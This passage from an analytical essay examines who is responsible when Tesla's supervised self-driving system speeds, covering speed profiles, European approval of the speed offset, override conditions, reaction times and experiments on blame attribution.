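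It works less well for moral responsibility, which also requires knowledge. With a written cost function, developers can change a weight and predict roughly what will happen. With a network, they may have to retrain it to find out. Suryana objects that methods based on imitation often lack a principled account of why the car should behave as it does, and copying drivers who speed gives no reason for speeding. His simulator experiments also suggest that data on behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing. Measurements may show that a car is too fast, but not that anyone at the company understood this and accepted responsibility for it.

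The two designs are more alike than they may seem, however. Geisslinger's planner relies on a neural network to predict what other people will do, so a bad prediction changes the car's behaviour even when every weight stays the same. Developers also don't need to foresee each road to know that their system tends to speed. They can learn this from test drives or from complaints by other owners who have had the same trouble as Lambert. Once the company has received those complaints, it can no longer say that it didn't know about the problem.

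The reply is also easiest to make about speed, because developers can limit speed without understanding the network. The software only has to compare the network's output speed with a maximum and use the lower of the two. A rule outside the network is much harder to write for how closely to follow a nervous cyclist or when to give way to someone who might be about to cross. Developers depend more on the data and the tests for those decisions, so the claim that nobody really chose the result is stronger there. That claim is very weak for the 78 km/h, because Tesla had offered drivers a limit of this kind and then removed it.

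## What does a user decide when handing over control?

When Lambert switched on Full Self-Driving for his guests, he made several decisions at once. He chose to use the system, to use it on a 50 km/h road, and to use it in Standard. He had also chosen to keep using it after months of missing the ability to set the speed himself. All of these decisions belong to the deployment layer, and a user needs different knowledge for each before it is fair to say that they chose the result.

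### What does a user need to know?

To decide whether to use a system, a user has to know what kind of system it is and how it tends to fail. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, repeats two of Tesla's warnings, that the car may suddenly make mistakes or unexpected manoeuvres and that the system is an early-access feature that calls for particular caution. Traficom adds that drivers may have to take over before the system asks them to. A driver who switches the system on understanding this has agreed to supervise a machine that makes mistakes, but a driver who believes that the car drives itself has not.

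Choosing the road requires knowing how the system behaves on roads of that kind. Lambert writes in Electrek that he is comfortable with his car cruising at 111 km/h on the highway in Standard, but he learned little from this about how it would drive in a 50 km/h zone. The system may also operate on unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual warns that it works less well on roads with sharp bends, according to Traficom, yet the software will overtake there too. An owner who has read the manual can avoid using the system on such roads, but one who hasn't will probably assume that it works well wherever it is available.

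A setting is the user's choice only if the user knows roughly what it will do. This is easy to know for a maximum speed but harder for Tesla's profiles. Since version 14, the software has set the speed from a mix of the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, according to the release notes in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’*. Someone who picks Standard can know that it is faster than Chill and slower than Hurry, but can find out what it does on a particular road only by trying it there. A profile may also control things that have little to do with speed. A driver who picks Hurry to save time, for example, also gets less strict attention monitoring, because Tesla relaxed it in the faster profiles in version 15.

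A user deciding whether to continue already has some evidence to go on. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) separates recklessness from negligence with the example of two drivers. The reckless driver knows that the brakes are bad and drives anyway, while the negligent one has never had them checked. The paper is mainly about developers' duties, but the distinction fits users as well. An owner who has seen Standard reach 78 km/h on this road and switches it on there again is reckless. One who has used Standard for months without ever looking at the speedometer is negligent. An owner may be neither the first time the car surprises them.

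An update can make some of that experience outdated. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that in Europe an authority tests every update before Tesla may ship it, while in the United States nobody approves driver-assistance software in advance. So American owners have more to relearn, and they can't as safely assume that someone else has checked the changes.

### How names and defaults affect that knowledge

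Much of what users believe about a system comes from the company that sells it. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains that the department considered this false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, and that it filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023. Tesla later dropped the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" and added the word "Supervised".

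Since then, Tesla has changed the system's name to suggest more autonomy in America and less in Europe. An American update in April 2026 changed "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" on the car's screen, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. In Europe, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" after the German transport ministry objected that the old name was somewhat misleading. Drivers on both continents still have to watch the road the whole time. A misleading name weakens the claim that a user knowingly agreed to supervise, but not for someone like Lambert, who knew exactly what he had switched on.

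The names of the profiles may mislead even careful users. Most people would probably take "Standard" to mean normal driving and would not expect "Chill" to speed. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that in version 14 both can exceed the posted limit. It also reports that Tesla changed the default from Standard to Sloth, the slowest profile, for new cars and for owners who activate the system for the first time. The new default is sensible because many people never change a default, so the developer in effect chooses for them, and Sloth is safer for people outside the car. Owners who later switch to Standard do so deliberately.

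A setting can also appear to control the car when it doesn't. After Tesla removed the speed offset from version 14, a similar number stayed in the menu, but it only triggers a warning. In *Less control on FSD v14*, a thread on a Cybertruck owners' forum, Djinndjinn describes setting it to zero, thinking it might affect the car's speed. The car drove on as before and kept dinging. This owner noticed at once, but someone who set it to 15 and drove only where Standard stayed below that might believe for weeks that they had capped the car's speed.

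Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest a remedy from American pension plans. Employees who choose among investment funds don't make the investment decisions themselves, so the law requires the plan to show them each fund's returns over 1, 5 and 10 years, next to a benchmark and in a form that is easy to compare. For AI travel assistants with different attitudes to risk, the equivalent would be figures such as the percentage of flights missed. For speed profiles, Tesla could publish how often and by how much each one exceeds the limit on 30, 50 and 100 km/h roads, and update the figures with each version. A driver who picked Standard after reading that it sometimes goes 28 km/h over the limit in a 50 km/h zone would have a much weaker complaint than Lambert.

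### From a number to a profile

Tesla's speed settings show how the same decision can move between user and developer. In the early "Beta" version of Full Self-Driving, a driver could let the car exceed the limit by a fixed amount or by a percentage, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s FSD Beta has a new Speed Limit Cruise Control feature*. A percentage allows a larger excess on faster roads. A driver who is happy to go 15 km/h over the limit on a 50 km/h road has to set 30%, but that setting allows 130 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 km/h.

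The old speed control was not perfect, although Lambert remembers it fondly. In October 2025 the owner of a new Model Y complained to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, that only percentages were available and that the car frequently ignored them, driving much faster or much slower than the value set. This is one unverified complaint, but if it is accurate, some owners could set a cap that gave them little control over the car's speed.

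Some reports date Tesla's removal of the offset in the United States to October 2025, and others to July 2026, the month of Lambert's ticket. For newer cars, the October date is correct. TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14.1 (2025.32.8.5) software update official release notes* (2025) reproduces Tesla's statement that the scroll wheel now adjusts the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection", and Electrek (2025) reported on 7 October 2025 that owners were starting to download version 14. On 27 October another owner complained to NHTSA that version 14 no longer allowed a maximum of, for example, 10% or 15% above the limit, as version 13 had.

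The later date may reflect the delayed release for older cars and Tesla's repetition of the sentence about the scroll wheel in later update notes. Version 14 at first ran only on cars with Tesla's newer HW4 computer, so owners of older cars kept the earlier software for longer. According to Tesla Mag, the notes for an update of 17 November 2026, which included a reduced version 14 for older cars, listed the scroll wheel feature as new.

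Version 14 added a Sloth profile below Chill. A later update added Mad Max above Hurry, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes, according to the notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. The notes for both updates state that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. A Teslarati writer who tested version 14.2.1 in November 2025 had the impression that each profile had its own preset maximum. He found the gap between Hurry and Mad Max so large that the car braked abruptly when he switched from Mad Max to Hurry. If he is right, the offset still exists, but Tesla now chooses it without telling the driver the number.

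Version 15, which Tesla began sending to early-access users on 21 November 2026, gives drivers back some control over speed. The car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera. According to the notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there until somebody deletes the location from a list in the service menu.

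This lets drivers avoid fines but not set their own speed. In terms of objective weights, the feature penalises being caught much more clearly than danger, although the two overlap where authorities put cameras at dangerous places. It probably would not have helped Lambert, since an officer in an oncoming car measured his speed. The saved locations also turn two impatient moments into a standing instruction. A driver who has forgotten them, or who borrowed the car, could pass the camera too fast without having decided to that day.

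### The European margin above the limit

When Tesla launched its supervised self-driving system in Europe, it offered drivers a numerical speed offset and a "contextual max speed" that adapts to traffic, instead of the American profiles, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 with an offset of up to 50% above the speed limit the car detects. Traficom points out that the offset sets a maximum. The car keeps adapting to the situation instead of holding that speed as cruise control would.

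Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the margin. The car might misread a speed limit and drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. The first reason supports letting a driver correct a misread sign, which is different from allowing 50% over a limit the car has read correctly. The second reason, which Lambert also gives, is stronger, but it hardly requires 75 km/h in a 50 zone. Traficom accepted that the margin gives useful flexibility but noted that it also enables intentional speeding, which is very common in Finland.

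In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against EU approval unless Tesla removed the function that lets its system exceed the speed limit. It argued that letting automated systems systematically speed "risks undermining the legal framework". In emails described by Electrek, an investigator at Sweden's other transport authority had written that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla allowed this. Estonia and Denmark had the same facts and allowed the system, reasoning that the driver remains responsible.

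The Danish road authority holds that a driver who sets the offset to 50% has decided to speed, as drivers have always been able to. The objection in the Swedish letter is to a manufacturer offering that choice in every car it sells. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, made the same objection when it wrote to ministers that the system can help a driver exceed the limit "by design". Both positions can be right, since the company still decided to build the function that the driver decided to use.

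Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister announced a compromise with Tesla on 6 October to limit the margin to 10% and promised to support approval across Europe. On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved the changes, which Tesla had formally requested. A notice on the RDW's website confirms the approval and the new name. Tesla Mag quotes the full statement, in which the RDW calls the changes minor and adds that the margin returns to 0% each time the driver starts the car and that other speed functions, which it does not specify, are off by default.

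These changes matter for the speed decision. On a 50 km/h road, the highest setting falls from 75 to 55. Lambert's 78 would have been over even the old European ceiling, and the 65 he wanted is over the new one. As an illustration, the fourth-power rule puts the fatal risk at 75 km/h at about five times the risk at 50, and the risk at 55 at about one and a half times, though it probably overstates the effect in towns. Driving at 55 instead of 50 saves at most six or seven seconds per kilometre. The driver also has to request the extra speed again on every trip, which makes it much harder to claim afterwards that the car chose to speed. Lautier points out in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that Tesla's release notes don't mention the reset. That omission is fairly harmless, because an uninformed driver ends up going slower than expected.

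The cap is a percentage of the speed limit that the software detects, so it depends on the car reading signs correctly. If the car mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one, it can drive at 50 km/h even with the margin set to zero. This might matter in practice, since Lautier reports that a Belgian pedestrian safety group found speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. That figure alone does not show how much of the speeding came from misread signs and how much from a generous margin.

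Sweden still wants no margin, according to Lautier, and France has refused to approve the system because of speeding in towns. In early December 2026, it was not known whether the compromise would hold across the EU. The committee of national experts that decides had met in June and October without voting, and the European Commission then moved the committee's next meeting from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) said a vote was possible that day. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals already granted, according to Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre*.

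### How much of the speed does each design leave to the user?

Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two ways of thinking about an AI system that acts for someone. A proxy should copy its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool should have one that its developers have set or tightly constrained to get good results. Developers' influence can also fall between these two, and Tesla has tried several levels of it.

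| Design | What the developer fixes | What the user decides on a 50 km/h road | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Nothing beyond the car's physical limits | Any speed | Ordinary cruise control |
| Guardrails | A ceiling | How far over the limit the car may go, up to 25 km/h before November 2026 and 5 km/h since | The European offset |
| Adjustable default | The starting value | Whether to change it | Europe's reset to 0%; Sloth for new American users |
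| Fixed menu | The options and what each one does | One of five styles, with no speed attached | The American profiles |
| One fixed profile | The whole driving style | Whether to get in | A robotaxi ride |

Real products combine these, as the European system now does with a guardrail and a default. A wider range of options also doesn't necessarily give the user more control. The five American profiles cover speeds from below the limit to far above it, while the European driver has a range of 5 km/h. But the European driver can set a maximum speed for the road ahead, whereas Lambert, using the American profiles, could only pick a driving style and see how fast the car went.

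Deferring to users as far as possible would make responsibility simpler, because a driver who had typed in 78 could not blame anyone else. But the proxy model suits decisions whose consequences fall mainly on the user, such as whether to risk a tight flight connection, and a driver's choice of speed also puts other people at risk. The argument for a guardrail is therefore strong at the upper end and weak at the lower end, where a user who wants to go slower than the software proposes rarely endangers anyone (a car crawling along a motorway would be an exception). This reasoning supports a firm ceiling set by the developer or regulator, and below it a maximum that the driver can set and the software obeys. The current European offset comes close to this design, at least where the car reads the limit correctly.

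### Owners, robotaxi companies and passengers

A private owner makes all the deployment decisions but learns about the system from one car. In June 2026 the Dutch regulator, RDW, reported in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system since April, or about 600 km per car. Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average once every 10,000 km. It would have occurred about 2,400 times across the fleet, but an average owner would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing it at least once.

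Tesla and the RDW can see the pattern in such data, but owners mostly can't. The RDW has raised the mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly, but it says that commercially sensitive information from manufacturers limits what it can publish. In its own summary, it says only that the 24 million km passed "without any relevant incidents". An owner can't learn from that which roads to avoid. It is therefore fair to expect a private owner only to read the manual, watch what the car does, and act on it.

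A company that runs robotaxis can know and do more than a car's owner. It chooses the service area, the hours and the settings for every car, and it has all of their records. If the cars drive too fast on one street, the company can lower their speed there or remove the street from the service area the same day, which benefits every passenger. Others can therefore ask more of the company, including that it look for faults before anyone complains. Tesla runs its own robotaxis around the clock in eight cities, according to Teslarati, so there it occupies both the design and deployment layers and can't reply, as it can to Lambert, that somebody else chose the profile.

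A passenger in a self-driving car decides whether to take the ride and where to go. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the 2016 collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus, in which the car wrongly predicted that the bus would yield. They assume that the person inside was neither asked nor able to supervise. They think it makes sense to hold Google at least partly responsible, even though the passenger picked the destination, because Google's engineers monitored the car and adjusted how it drove. Google accepted some responsibility at the time. A robotaxi passenger knows about as much as an ordinary taxi passenger but has less influence, because there is no driver to ask to slow down. The passenger has little to justify unless they tampered with the car or knew of a danger and didn't report it.

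Private ownership of driverless cars will blur these roles. In November 2026 Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi, for personal use at $29,990, with deliveries planned for December. A buyer will own the car and send it places, but will ride in it as a passenger. The owner's remaining duties are closer to those of someone who maintains a machine: having the brakes and tyres checked, installing updates, and stopping use of the car once it has behaved dangerously. The checks need some attention because, as Traficom notes, Tesla's maintenance programme includes no regular condition inspections. The owner would decide how the car drives only to the extent that Tesla provides settings for it.

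### Does choosing to delegate mean accepting the results?

A spokesperson for the Danish road authority told Reuters that drivers are fully responsible when they use the system, including for keeping to the speed limit. There is a good case for this, since nobody has to switch the system on and the person who does gets the benefit. Tesla tells drivers in its manual not to rely on the system alone for speed limits, and Lambert accepts the principle that drivers are responsible. The coin toss also seems to support it, because an owner who knows that the software is unpredictable has chosen something unpredictable.

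But someone who tosses a coin knows both possible outcomes, so they accept uncertainty only within a known range. An owner who picks the Standard profile can be said to accept 60 km/h in a 50 zone, because owners generally know that it exceeds the limit. Whether they also accepted 78 km/h depends on whether they had any reason to expect it.

What a user decides when handing over control also depends on what the developer invited them to expect. Clatterbuck and colleagues, drawing on philosophical work on trust, use the story that Immanuel Kant's walks were so regular that people could set their clocks by them. If Kant skipped a walk, a neighbour with a slow clock could be disappointed but not betrayed, because Kant had promised nothing. The maker of a scheduling app that fails is in a worse position, since it knows that people rely on the app and offers it for that purpose. In its manual,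 Tesla tries to avoid making a promise about speed. But by removing the driver's speed setting and supplying a profile called Standard, it invites drivers to rely on its judgement of a suitable speed, and it can't fairly use the manual to withdraw all of that invitation.

The reply that nobody consents to what they could not foresee or limit combines two separate conditions. If a cap at 65 had worked, Lambert would not have needed to predict how fast the software would drive, because it could not have exceeded 65. Without the cap, his choice of Standard is informed only if he can predict what Standard does. So a developer that removes a limit increases what users must know, and should give them that information. Tesla removed the limit and published no speeds for the profiles, so it is in a weak position to argue that users accepted those speeds.

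Owners can still leave the system off, so the reply can't excuse everything. That choice is crude because it is all-or-nothing, and a person may reasonably use a system they mostly like without endorsing every part of it, but each bad experience weakens the excuse. A pedestrian delegated nothing, so Lambert and Tesla may both owe that person an explanation, whichever of them agreed to accept the risk.

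Lambert has since decided to use the system only on the highway and drive the side streets himself. If he switched it on in Standard on the same road and it went to 78 again, he could no longer say he had not foreseen it.

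## When can a person who may override be held responsible?

Lambert could also have braked. He chose Standard before the car sped up, but he was still in the driving seat at 78 km/h. How much this adds to his responsibility depends on what he could realistically have done in the time he had.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues approach such questions with a rule from earlier research on how people and machines share control. Under this rule, a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Authority is what someone is allowed to do. Ability includes skill, awareness of what is going on, and the tools and time to act on it.

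The driver of a partly automated car has the authority to brake, steer or take over at any time. The usual problem is a lack of ability. If the car alerts its driver only at the last second, the driver can do very little. Long stretches with nothing to do also reduce drivers' ability to step in, because they lose track of the traffic and may gradually lose some of their skill. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that giving a human the final say is not enough if the human lacks the ability to use it.

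The rule sets only an upper limit on how responsible someone is. Read literally, it would also completely excuse a driver who is asleep, because they have no ability at all. The natural fix is to count the ability a person would have had if they had prepared and paid attention as others could fairly expect. This is also why a drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible. Most of the disagreement about drivers who supervise automated cars is then about how long a willing person can keep watching a machine that is nearly always right.

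### Five conditions for a real override

It is fair to hold someone responsible for not overriding a system if they could notice the problem, understand that it called for action and act in time, and if they had a working control and faced no penalty for using it. The first three conditions concern ability, and the other two are closer to authority. All five must be met, because even a fully attentive driver can't stop a car if the brake pedal doesn't work.

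It can be hard for a driver to understand when the system needs overriding. A driver who sees the car drift towards a cyclist may reasonably think that it is about to correct itself, as it has many times before, and by the time this looks wrong there may be little room left. Version 15 of Tesla's software adds a display called Reality View, which shows drivers the system's planned actions, according to the release notes in Teslarati. That should help if the display is accurate, although a driver looking at it is not watching the road. Speeding is easier to recognise, because the driver only has to compare the speedometer with the sign.

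The condition about penalties is easy to overlook. Suppose a company marks down the people who supervise its test cars for every intervention that turns out to have been unnecessary. They have full authority on paper, but they will learn to wait a little longer each time, and the company can't then fairly complain that they waited too long.

### How much time does a person need?

The stopping-distance illustration shows how much the time condition matters. With 30 m of sight, a car travelling at 62 km/h can just stop if it reacts in half a second, but it hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h if it needs 1.5 seconds. Suppose the software misses the obstacle and a human supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react. A supervisor who is watching, reacts quickly and brakes as hard as the car can will still hit the obstacle at nearly full speed.

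The table repeats the illustration for other reaction times.

| Time until the brakes bite | Speed on reaching the obstacle, from 62 km/h | Highest speed from which the car could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Stops in time | 62 km/h |
| 1 s | 39 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 56 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 2 s | 62 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 5 s | 62 km/h | 20 km/h |

The car reaches the obstacle after 1.7 seconds, so anyone who takes longer than that to take over doesn't brake before the impact. The takeover times that Calvert and colleagues cite start at 2 seconds.

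A speed that is safe while the software works may therefore leave a human too little time to step in when it fails. If developers want to count the driver as a back-up on this road, they have to set the speed to suit the driver's reaction time, which means 45 km/h or less. At 62 km/h the driver still has the legal authority to override but can't do so in time, and whoever chose that speed is poorly placed to blame the driver for reacting too slowly.

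Steady speeding is very different, because the driver doesn't have to react within two seconds. At 78 km/h a car takes 46 seconds to cover a kilometre, and a driver who glanced at the speedometer every ten seconds would see that speed four times. Lambert may have had only about four seconds between passing 65 and reaching 78, as estimated earlier, but a driver who misses those four seconds can still brake a second later. The longer the car holds that speed, the weaker his excuse becomes. If the officer measured 78 just as the car reached it, Lambert has a fair excuse for reaching 78 but a poorer one for already being well over 50.

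Letting a car speed also leaves the driver less time to intervene later. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and the same brakes, a car needs about 35 m to stop from 50 km/h and 66 m from 78 km/h. If a child steps out 50 m ahead, a driver at 50 km/h can stop in time, but a driver at 78 km/h hits the child at about 54 km/h. The second driver could not prevent the collision once the child appeared, but had plenty of time to slow down beforehand. Responsibility therefore depends on more than the final seconds. Still, not every failed override goes back to an earlier lapse. In the example with 30 m of sight, the driver may have had no reason to think that 62 km/h was too fast.

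### Overrides that slow the car and overrides that speed it up

A driver can override a car with the accelerator as well as the brake. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used the early "Beta" version of Full Self-Driving. One kept a foot almost always on the accelerator, ready to overrule the car if it braked suddenly. Another disengaged the system by braking when the car was slow to react to a stop sign. Both said they felt safe, even though the car wasn't doing what they wanted, because they could correct it. The interviews contained 26 passages in which people described the car's braking as safe, and in seven of those it had not braked as they expected.

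The researchers recruited these owners through social media and found the passages with a keyword search, so the counts don't show how common either habit is. The two habits carry different risks. Pressing the accelerator makes sense if the car brakes for no reason and someone close behind might hit it. Otherwise it usually increases the danger to people outside the car, and a foot resting on the accelerator has further to move when the driver needs the brake.

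It also changes who is responsible for the speed. A driver who fails to slow the car has left the software's speed in place, and may not have noticed it or known what to do. Pressing the accelerator to go faster meets all five conditions, because the driver has noticed the speed, judged it too low and used a control that worked. In version 15, someone who presses the accelerator to cancel the slowdown at a speed camera has chosen the resulting speed about as fully as any ordinary driver, and can hardly blame the profile. Tesla still has to explain why it made cancelling so easy.

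Overriding the system to slow down is also less convenient than overriding it to go faster. Pressing the accelerator cancels the camera slowdown, while braking, according to the second owner, disengages the system. A driver who only wants 65 instead of 78 therefore has to take over the driving or try a slower profile, which may be too slow. The inconvenience is small, but slowing down is the safer of the two corrections. Developers could remove the inconvenience, for example by letting a light tap on the brake lower the target speed by 5 km/h while the system stays on.

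### Can people stay ready to take over?

The calculations so far have assumed that the driver is paying attention. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) summarises research that makes this doubtful. Drivers who supervise automation tend to pick up their phones or let their minds wander, and often don't notice that they have stopped paying attention. When they have to take over, they first need to work out what is happening around them, and a sudden failure may not leave enough time for that. Even highly trained pilots find it hard to supervise an autopilot for long periods.

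A second problem is that people may feel less responsible for what a car does when they do less of the driving. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, cite earlier findings that people's sense of agency, the feeling that they caused an action, declines as automation increases, and that people who lack this feeling are less willing to accept moral responsibility for the results. The law may still put the whole duty on the driver, but a driver who doesn't feel responsible for the speed is probably less likely to check it.

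Crash figures from real roads are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* (2026) covers press reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Among the contributing factors, distraction stood at 28.7% for cars with low-level automation and 9.8% for other motor vehicles. Speeding was at 24.0% against 13.1%, and fatigue at 18.5% against 12.1%. Journalists may be keener to report a crash if the driver was on the phone while the car steered, and people who buy such cars may drive differently with or without the automation. A car that has driver assistance also isn't necessarily using it when it crashes. The speeding figure is still notable because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also mention speeding as one way drivers adapt to steering assistance.

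Better software can make the supervisor's job harder. Tesla claims in its notes for version 15 that it improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver used to meet a dangerous failure every 10,000 km and missed one in a hundred, which would mean a crash every million km. If failures become 25 times rarer, a person who drives 12,500 km a year will meet one every 20 years on average. Suppose that this driver, out of practice and not expecting a failure, now misses one in ten. Crashes still become two and a half times rarer, so the new software is safer overall. But the driver is ten times as likely to miss any given failure, and it is less fair to treat the resulting crash as mainly the driver's fault.

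Manufacturers can address inattention by monitoring the driver. A car that detects a lapse can warn the driver or, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest, move to a fallback state. Monitoring probably works better for some lapses than others. A camera can see that a driver is looking at a phone, but someone staring at the road while thinking about something else looks much like someone paying attention.

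Tesla's version 15 made the monitoring work more often for drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, which is an improvement, but also made it less strict in the faster profiles. The rule about ability suggests it should be stricter there, since a driver who looks away for two seconds covers 28 m at 50 km/h and 43 m at 78 km/h, and needs more distance to stop at the higher speed. The change might be defensible if drivers who choose Hurry or Mad Max are more experienced, or use those profiles mainly on motorways, where there are no pedestrians and fewer surprises. Tesla gave no reason in the notes, so the change looks like a concession to drivers who find the warnings annoying. After a crash in Mad Max, Tesla would also find it harder to say that the driver should have been watching, because it had chosen to check less carefully whether they were.

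### A simulator test of silent failures

George and colleagues tested how people intervene when automation fails without warning. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Each run lasted about 100 seconds on a two-way rural road. The participant's car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, which had five oncoming vehicles. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected him, and would have hit him if the participant had not intervened.

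The researchers compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver can feel how the automation is steering and push against it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver turns the wheel with more than a small force, the automation stops steering, and it starts to resume once the driver has relaxed for more than a second. Each participant did one manual run and then four runs with each system, in random order.

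Participants reacted faster to the failure under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers timed the reactions. Under shared control they used the first conflict between the two forces on the wheel, and under traded control the moment when the driver took over. The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist is better evidence, and it was longer under shared control, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants also needed less peak force under shared control, though they corrected the car more often.

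Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that people who react late have to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge. The study found no clear link between how often participants took over and how responsible they felt. In written comments, some said they felt less responsible when the wheel pushed them into a move, or on a straight, monotonous stretch of road. One felt more responsible because they didn't trust the system. If that is typical, advertising that builds trust in a car may make people worse at supervising it.

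George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The sample was small and fairly uniform, and both control systems were deliberately simple, without the warnings that a real car would give. The experiment also made it easy to stay alert. Participants drove for only about 14 minutes in total, and they knew that the system might fail because the researchers had told them so and it failed in every automated run. The study is therefore better evidence about the control condition than about noticing. It didn't test control of speed, because participants couldn't use the pedals, which one of them gave as a reason for feeling less in control. But if a wheel that lets drivers feel what the automation is about to do helps them to intervene in time, an accelerator pedal that pushed back above the driver's chosen speed might help them to intervene when the car is speeding.

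### Whom do people blame?

Two sets of earlier experiments examined how outsiders divide blame after a crash. In 2017, Awad, Levine and colleagues gave 786 Americans short stories about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first (*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, 2018). Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story, the main driver keeps the car on course towards a pedestrian, the second does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

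When the machine drove and the human supervised, the ratings averaged 72.7 for the human and 57.2 for the machine. When machines filled both roles, each scored about 68. The machine made the same mistake in both versions, but participants blamed it less when a human shared the blame. A second study with the same story added an ordinary car and a fully automated one. Participants blamed the car or its maker much less when a human supervised (59.5) than when the car was fully automated (75.6), but they blamed the supervisor (70.2) almost as much as the driver of an ordinary car (75.7).

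In another story, the main driver is right and the second driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake, human or machine. A human supervisor who wrongly intervened scored 86.9, 14 points more than one who wrongly did nothing, which is similar to the penalty in the fifth condition. A supervisor who worries about blame and is unsure whether the car is making a mistake has some reason not to intervene.

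The preference for blaming the human is less solid than the first results suggest. In the published version, Awad and Levine (2020) report further studies in which both drivers err. The human received about 17 points more blame in the first two studies and 11 in a fourth with 375 people, but only 2.6 in a fifth with 2,000 and 3.6 in a study where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The human was blamed more each time, but an effect that varies this much must depend heavily on the story or the participants. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead, but a gap of 2.6 points supports that worry much less than one of 17.

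Beckers and colleagues looked more directly at ability. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a partly automated car that drives well for a long time, then suddenly signals the driver to take over and crashes when the driver fails to. In one story, the driver is fully attentive. In two, the driver is distracted on purpose, by looking for a podcast or reading news articles. In the other two, the driver's mind wanders to dinner or holiday plans.

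Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but neither judgment had a detectable effect on blame. In the statistical model, a driver whom a participant rated 10 points more able received less than 1 point more responsibility, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Distracted drivers received more blame than attentive ones, but it didn't matter whether the distraction was deliberate. On the 100-point scale, the car received an estimated 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Participants did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act.

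Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between what people demand of drivers and what drivers can do. They may be right, but the experiment alone can't establish it. The researchers asked how far each party was "responsible" and deliberately left open whether this meant legal, causal or moral responsibility, or the duties of a role. A participant thinking of the driver's duty to supervise had no reason to rate a distracted driver as less responsible. Most participants also knew little about such cars. Of the 250 recruits, 137 had never driven one and another 64 rarely did.

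*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 people about a legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the responsibility that participants put on the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a scale of 1 to 7, and ratings of the human's control fell from 5.07 to 3.32. This seems to contradict Beckers and colleagues, who found no reduction in responsibility. One explanation is that the legal scenarios gave the human less authority, while the drivers in Beckers and colleagues' study kept all of their authority and lost only ability. Earlier studies that they cite fit this explanation, because people do shift blame to the manufacturer when a car has no wheel, pedals or switch for the occupant to use. If this is right, the public already accepts the part of the rule about authority but needs an explanation of the part about ability.

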